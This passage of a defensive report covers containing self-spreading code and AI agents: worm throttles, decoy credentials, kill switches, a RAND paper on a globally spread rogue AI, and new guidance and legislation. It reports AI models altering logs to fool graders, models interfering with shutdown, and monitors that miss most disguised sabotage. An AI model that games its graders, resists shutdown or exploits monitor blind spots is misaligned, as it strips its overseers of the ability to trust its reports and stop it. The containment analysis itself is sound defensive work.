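If a worm tries $r$ new addresses per second, the queue grows by $r-1$ per second and fills after about $100/(r-1)$ seconds. For a test worm that made 20 attempts per second, the formula gives 5.3 seconds. The throttle actually took 5.44 seconds to stop it, and five connections got out in that time. The throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in 0.25 seconds, with one connection getting out, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds, with none. The times for Nimda and Slammer are shorter than the formula gives, perhaps because those worms sent their probes in bursts.

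The throttle protects other machines, not the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many machines have it. When Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm among 16 unthrottled machines, it infected them all in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of them hardly changed that time, probably because one unthrottled machine can search such a small network by itself. With three-quarters throttled, the worm reached about half the machines in 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70. With all 16 throttled, it did not spread.

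Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, used failed connections to detect worms. Most addresses that a scanning worm tries do not answer, whereas most connections by ordinary programs succeed. Their detector gives each machine a score that rises with failed connections and falls with successful ones, and blocks the machine when the score gets too high. It can stop a scanning machine in fewer than ten attempts. In 72 minutes of traffic between the internet and a laboratory with 6,000 machines, six of the laboratory's own machines reached a score of five, all for harmless reasons such as checking printers. The researchers could not get recordings of traffic inside an organisation, where the detector would have to work, so its false alarm rate there is unknown.

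They also ran a version of the throttle on the same traffic. It would have badly delayed one mail server and three of the servers that look up internet addresses, which contact new machines all day. An agent that does research on the web or installs a lot of software may look similar, so an operator should measure what agents normally do before setting a limit.

Weaver and colleagues argue that these controls belong in the network's own equipment, because a worm that takes over a machine can switch off any protection there. The Bristol tests had a similar separation, with Nimda running in a Windows virtual machine and the throttle built into the Linux system underneath. An operator can do the same with an agent's sandbox by putting the throttle on the host.

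### What the brakes miss

Both brakes miss code that makes few attempts, makes them slowly or already has its targets' addresses. Weaver and colleagues calculated how fast a slow-scanning worm can spread in a network with 65,536 addresses, 256 of them vulnerable, when half of its attempts go to that network. An infected machine then needs 512 attempts on average to find another victim. At one attempt per second, which the throttle allows indefinitely, that takes 8.5 minutes. Their own detector aims to catch anything faster than one attempt per minute. At that rate, finding another victim takes 8.5 hours, which gives people time to notice. They call these figures doubling times, but with exponential growth the number of infected machines would double sooner, after 5.9 minutes or 5.9 hours.

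Neither limit would have done much against the Toronto worm, which gained a new machine about every seven hours, or against Shai-Hulud, which published its copies through a registry that its victims used every day. A script with a list of servers and a password that works on all of them makes hardly any failed connections.

Decoys are better suited to that kind of spread. A decoy credential looks like a real password or token, but no legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to log in with it is a reliable sign that something is wrong. Suppose one in four of the credentials on each machine is a decoy, and the code picks one at random each time it spreads. The chance that it makes five attempts without using a decoy is $0.75^5$, or about 24%, and for ten attempts it is about 6%. Code that tries every credential it finds will hit a decoy on the first machine, but decoys won't detect code that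 uses only the credential its agent was given.

For that last case, the service that checks logins can count how many machines each credential is used on. If an agent's token normally logs in to two servers, the service can refuse a third and raise an alert. This applies the throttle's idea to logins instead of addresses. It would suit the Toronto worm, whose clearest trace was the same credential appearing on one machine after another.

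Unused network addresses can also serve as decoys. Weaver and colleagues describe commercial products that watch for connections to these addresses, since nobody has a reason to contact an address that no machine uses.

On a single machine, the equivalent control is a limit on starting programs. The host should cap both how many programs a sandbox runs at once and how many it starts per hour, because the first cap alone does not stop a script that restarts itself each time it ends. The hourly limit has to allow for builds and tests, which start thousands of short programs. Reaching the limit should alert someone. Otherwise the script fails without anyone noticing, and the agent may try something else.

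All of this depends on records that the code cannot change. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### How long a person can take

If the number of infected machines doubles every $d$ hours, a delay of $t$ hours multiplies it by $2^{t/d}$. With the Toronto worm's plain average doubling time of 38 hours, an 11-day delay allows 264/38, or about seven, doublings. The number of infected machines would then grow roughly 120-fold if nothing restricts the worm. Eleven days is a realistic delay, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for slightly longer than that in July before the decisive alert. With the 8.5-second doubling time first reported for Slammer, the same growth takes about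 a minute.

The formula also gives the longest delay that keeps an outbreak within a chosen size. An outbreak grows from one infected machine to ten in $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, doublings.

| Worm | Doubling time | Growth in 30 minutes | Time to go from one machine to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Everything it can reach | 28 seconds |
| Blaster | 9 minutes | 10-fold | 30 minutes |
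| Code Red | 23 minutes | 2.5-fold | 76 minutes |
| Conficker | 3 hours | 12% | 10 hours |
| Toronto worm | 38 hours | 1% | 5 days |

The 30-minute column matches OpenAI's new deadline for ruling out a false alarm. Such a deadline can keep an outbreak to ten machines only if the number of infected machines takes more than nine minutes to double, assuming the alert comes with the first infection. A company whose staff go home on Friday evening and return on Monday morning has a reaction time of 63 hours. For the same limit, it would need a doubling time of at least 19 hours, and only the Toronto worm in the table spread that slowly.

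Noticing a spread and deciding to stop it often take longer than shutting it down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that none of the incidents it examined from that summer had real-time monitoring. That claim seems too strong for OpenAI, because its on-call staff received an alert on 27 June but let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After running exercises in 2025 in which an AI developer lost control of a system, the institute concluded that monitoring and response methods lagged well behind what models could do.

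Operators can't know the doubling time of code that doesn't exist yet, so they have to plan for a short one. The stops that limit a single machine, agent or credential need to be automatic: blocking a machine's new connections when it scans, freezing a sandbox that starts too many programs, suspending a credential when a decoy next to it is used, and holding any unplanned release of a package. The worm at Postman finished publishing in 15 minutes, so even a prompt human response would have come too late to hold those releases.

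These stops are small and easy to reverse, which matters because they will sometimes be wrong. Disconnecting a whole company is a large step and hard to reverse, so a person should normally decide it. Someone must have the authority to do so at any hour, and the operator should settle in advance what happens if nobody answers an alert. Pausing all agents is a reasonable default in that case. Some work would be lost, but an automatic shutdown of the whole network would let an attacker, or one agent in a dispute with another, cause an outage by triggering false alarms.

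Weaver and colleagues propose a compromise in which each detector becomes slightly more sensitive whenever another detector blocks a machine. In their simulations, very small adjustments greatly reduced how many machines a worm infected once it was able to spread. The researchers assumed that detectors communicate instantly, but real ones might communicate too slowly to keep up with a fast worm.

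### What a kill switch can cut

A kill switch disables something specific, which the code may not depend on. A switch fails safe if the activity it controls stops when the switch breaks or loses contact with its operator.

| What it cuts | Who holds it | Could the code disable it? | Does it fail safe? | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Whoever runs the harness | Yes, if both run under one account | No | Programs the agent started |
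| The machine or sandbox | The host's administrator | Only after escaping | No | Copies elsewhere and saved files |
| The network path | The network's administrator | Only by taking over network equipment | Yes, if blocking is the default | Code already on each machine |
| A credential | The service that accepts it | Only if it can issue new ones | Only if the credential expires soon | Accounts and copies already made |
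| Access to the model | The model's provider or host | Not from outside the provider's systems | Not usually | Plain scripts, and copies that have another model |
| A permission that lapses unless renewed | Whoever renews it | Yes, if the code makes the check itself | Yes | Code that runs where nothing checks |

Stopping the agent's process is the most obvious measure, but it is incomplete because scripts and sub-agents that the agent started may keep running, and scheduled jobs may start later. It should still come first, because a running agent could restart whatever the operator removes. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown switch should be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

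Cutting access to the model stops every agent that depends on it, wherever the agent is running, but it doesn't stop plain scripts. For a single deployment, pausing the virtual machine from the host is the most complete option, because it stops both agents and scripts and preserves the contents of memory for investigators. If the code has spread across several machines, cutting network access should come first, because it doesn't require knowing which machines have copies.

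### Two worms with an off switch

*The "Worm" Programs* (1982) describes worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp built at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center to do useful work on idle office computers. When one computer dropped out, the others looked for a replacement. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning computers all over the building had crashed. When people restarted the machines, the worm loaded and crashed them again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted.

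They had built in an emergency stop. A separate program sent a shutdown message to every copy over the network, and all of them quit, leaving about 100 crashed machines behind. The stop worked because they had written it in advance, every copy was listening for the message, and the corruption had not damaged that part of the program.

WannaCry, which began to spread on 12 May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address that afternoon and registered it to track the infections, which made new copies quit almost everywhere.

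The worm's developers probably meant the check to detect analysts' test environments, some of which answer every request, rather than to serve as a public off switch. The switch had serious gaps. It did not recover files that were already encrypted. The worm still ran on machines that could not reach the web directly, because they got no answer. A company that blocked the suspicious address, as many would by instinct, turned the worm back on in its own network. Within days, other people had released versions with a different address or no check at all.

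Both worms ran unless they received a signal to stop, so the copies would have kept running if the stop message had failed to arrive at PARC or if Hutchins's server had gone offline. A permission that expires reverses this default, because the code may run only while someone keeps renewing the permission.

Suppose the host deletes every sandbox whose permission is more than ten minutes old, and a controller renews the permissions of those that behave normally. If the operator stops the renewals, every sandbox will be deleted within ten minutes, even if the operator doesn't know where they all are. A worm that doubles every nine minutes could slightly more than double in that time, and one like the Toronto worm would barely grow. But a 15-minute controller outage would also stop all the legitimate work, so operators will want permissions to last longer than their usual outages.

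The host must enforce the limit, because code can edit a check inside itself, as the Toronto worm did. Agents that need a long-running program could also start it through a launcher that renews the program's permission to run, which would give ordinary background jobs something like the PARC stop message. A script that an agent started another way would lack this stop, but its sandbox would still expire.

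### Copies on other people's machines

None of these switches works on a copy on someone else's computer, because the operator has no account there and cannot stop its processes or change its network. Breaking in to delete the copy would be illegal in most countries, and a well-meant repair can do a lot of harm, as Welchia did.

The operator can still withdraw anything it supplies to copies on other people's machines, such as a credential or access to a hosted model. A copy that carries an open-weight model needs neither. Beyond that, the operator depends on the owners of those machines to remove the copies, which can take years. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker six years after the response to it began.

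*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, assumes that an AI system has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the 48 contiguous states with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse's electric field to a tenth, and data centres may be well shielded by accident. Damage to the power grid is probably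 more certain, and people would need the grid in order to respond. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

The second option is to shut down the internet. The US government could try to take control of the large networks that carry most long-distance traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. It may have more control over the directory that turns names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the country. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and software can use the numerical addresses without it. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, though disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most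 traffic. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

The third measure is to release other software against it, either programs that multiply and use up the computing power it needs, or a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes it. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative, because a hunter with enough autonomy to succeed might not stay under human control. Vermeer also suggests layering the three measures, but they could easily interfere with each other, since a hunter that spreads through the internet could not reach its targets after the internet was shut down.

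Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable against a global spread, that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as segmentation and cutting power to a data centre, which are much more practical and are the ones an operator has.

### Official advice and proposed laws

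In interim advice published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the centre warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and wants controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the centre recommends keeping agents, their supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible. This makes it easier to disconnect one without the others.

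The centre also suggests that organisations may want to run new autonomous work only in office hours until they have shown that their controls work, so that none of it runs over the 63-hour weekend. It says they should make it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's traffic back to its operator. Anyone who found a copy on their machine would then know whom to call.

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require some AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or selected accounts,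 and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident, and an appeal would not suspend the order. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and its records, which would help investigators.

The bill was still before the House in September. It might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents in structured testing and OpenAI had not released the research model to anyone. A court might decide that breaking into another company is no longer testing, but the bill's text should settle this. A more basic problem is that the bill is about access to models, so a shutdown order would leave plain scripts and downloaded open-weight models running.

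Governments can already cut access to some models. Lieu points out that on 12 June 2026 an export control directive from the US Commerce Department led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, because the government judged their safeguards too weak. Lieu considers this an argument for the bill, since officials had to improvise with a trade rule that left them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. In the European Union, the Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled from the market since 2 August, according to The Next Web (2026). Both powers are too slow to stop a worm as it spreads, so they are better suited to keeping a dangerous model offline after an incident.

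### What companies have promised

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a step towards what it calls "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company told two members of Congress on 2 September that its engineers were building these procedures, but it has given no date for them and has not explained which issues would trigger a shutdown. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not provide the logs of the July attack.

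Anthropic has focused on whether automated monitors can detect sabotage. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test with 40 simulated attacks, in which the monitors examined each attack ten times. They caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. The 50% of malicious behaviour that Axios says monitoring caught can only be the share of attacks caught at least once. If the other 12 attacks were each caught between one and nine times, the monitors succeeded in 23–47% of all examinations. A kill switch triggered by such a monitor would miss more attacks than it stopped, at least when the attacks are designed to be hard to detect. Code that an agent writes without trying to hide it should be easier to catch.

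Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This range of options is sensible because staff will hesitate less to stop one agent than to stop hundreds. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios's coverage cites no test of this claim, and blocking credentials would not stop a script that doesn't use them.

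In 2024, the Center for a New American Security made a more ambitious proposal, that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence. The licence would be built into the hardware and would expire, which could stop a copied model on a stranger's computer. The scheme would require cooperation among the countries that have access to such chips, and existing versions of the technology would need better protection against attack. It would not affect ordinary scripts, which run on ordinary processors.

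Any kill switch an operator chooses needs regular tests. OpenAI now recommends using AI agents to check continuously that security boundaries still hold, because unrelated changes can open a gap unnoticed. A kill switch drill can be simpler: some staff start a harmless program in several sandboxes, others use the switch without knowing which ones, and then staff check from outside whether anything is still running. The time this takes is the part of the real reaction time spent shutting a spread down.

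### Cleaning up in order

To isolate the spread, the operator first pauses the agents and stops any system that launches new ones, then disconnects the machines from each other. This should include every machine that an infected one could reach, not only those that show symptoms. Backup and synchronisation jobs need to stop too, or they may copy the code into storage. Pausing machines is better than switching them off, because a program that exists only in memory would disappear with the power before anyone can examine it.

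**Preserving evidence.** Once the affected machines are isolated, the code stops spreading to others, and investigators can take a few hours without making the outbreak worse. They should save the disks and memory of several affected machines, the agents' session records and memory files, and the network and login records, and keep all of it offline. The session records may show why the agent wrote the code, and without them it may write the same code again when given the same task.

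Staff should revoke and replace every credential that the code could have read, since the records may not show everything it used. That includes keys that can issue other credentials, and any accounts that the code or the agent created. Staff should isolate the affected machines first, partly because some malware, such as ChainDrop, reacts when its stolen token stops working. Once the machines are offline, staff should revoke any credential that someone is already using elsewhere without waiting for the evidence. They should rebuild each machine before giving it new credentials, or the code may steal those too.

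Before a machine restarts, staff should fix the flaw or change the shared password that let the code in. They should rebuild the machine from an image made before the first infection, and check work files and agent memory separately. Machines should return to the network in small groups that stay separate at first, so that a surviving copy can reach far fewer of them. If each rebuilt machine has a 1% chance of still holding a copy, the chance that at least one does is 87% among 200 machines and about 10% in a group of ten. New equipment should also be checked before it is connected. In August 2018, more than a year after the original WannaCry outbreak, a variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new tool without first checking it for viruses.

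Staff should keep watching for the code after removing it. Revoked credentials can serve as decoys, because any attempt to use one suggests that a copy has survived somewhere or that a person still has the stolen data. Monitoring should last at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled runs of any program, so that a job set for the end of the month has time to run. Staff should also scan any older backup before restoring it. How soon they would notice a return depends on how fast the code spreads and how good their monitoring is. If the monitoring can detect ten infected machines but not one, a single surviving copy of something like the Toronto worm would stay hidden for about five days.
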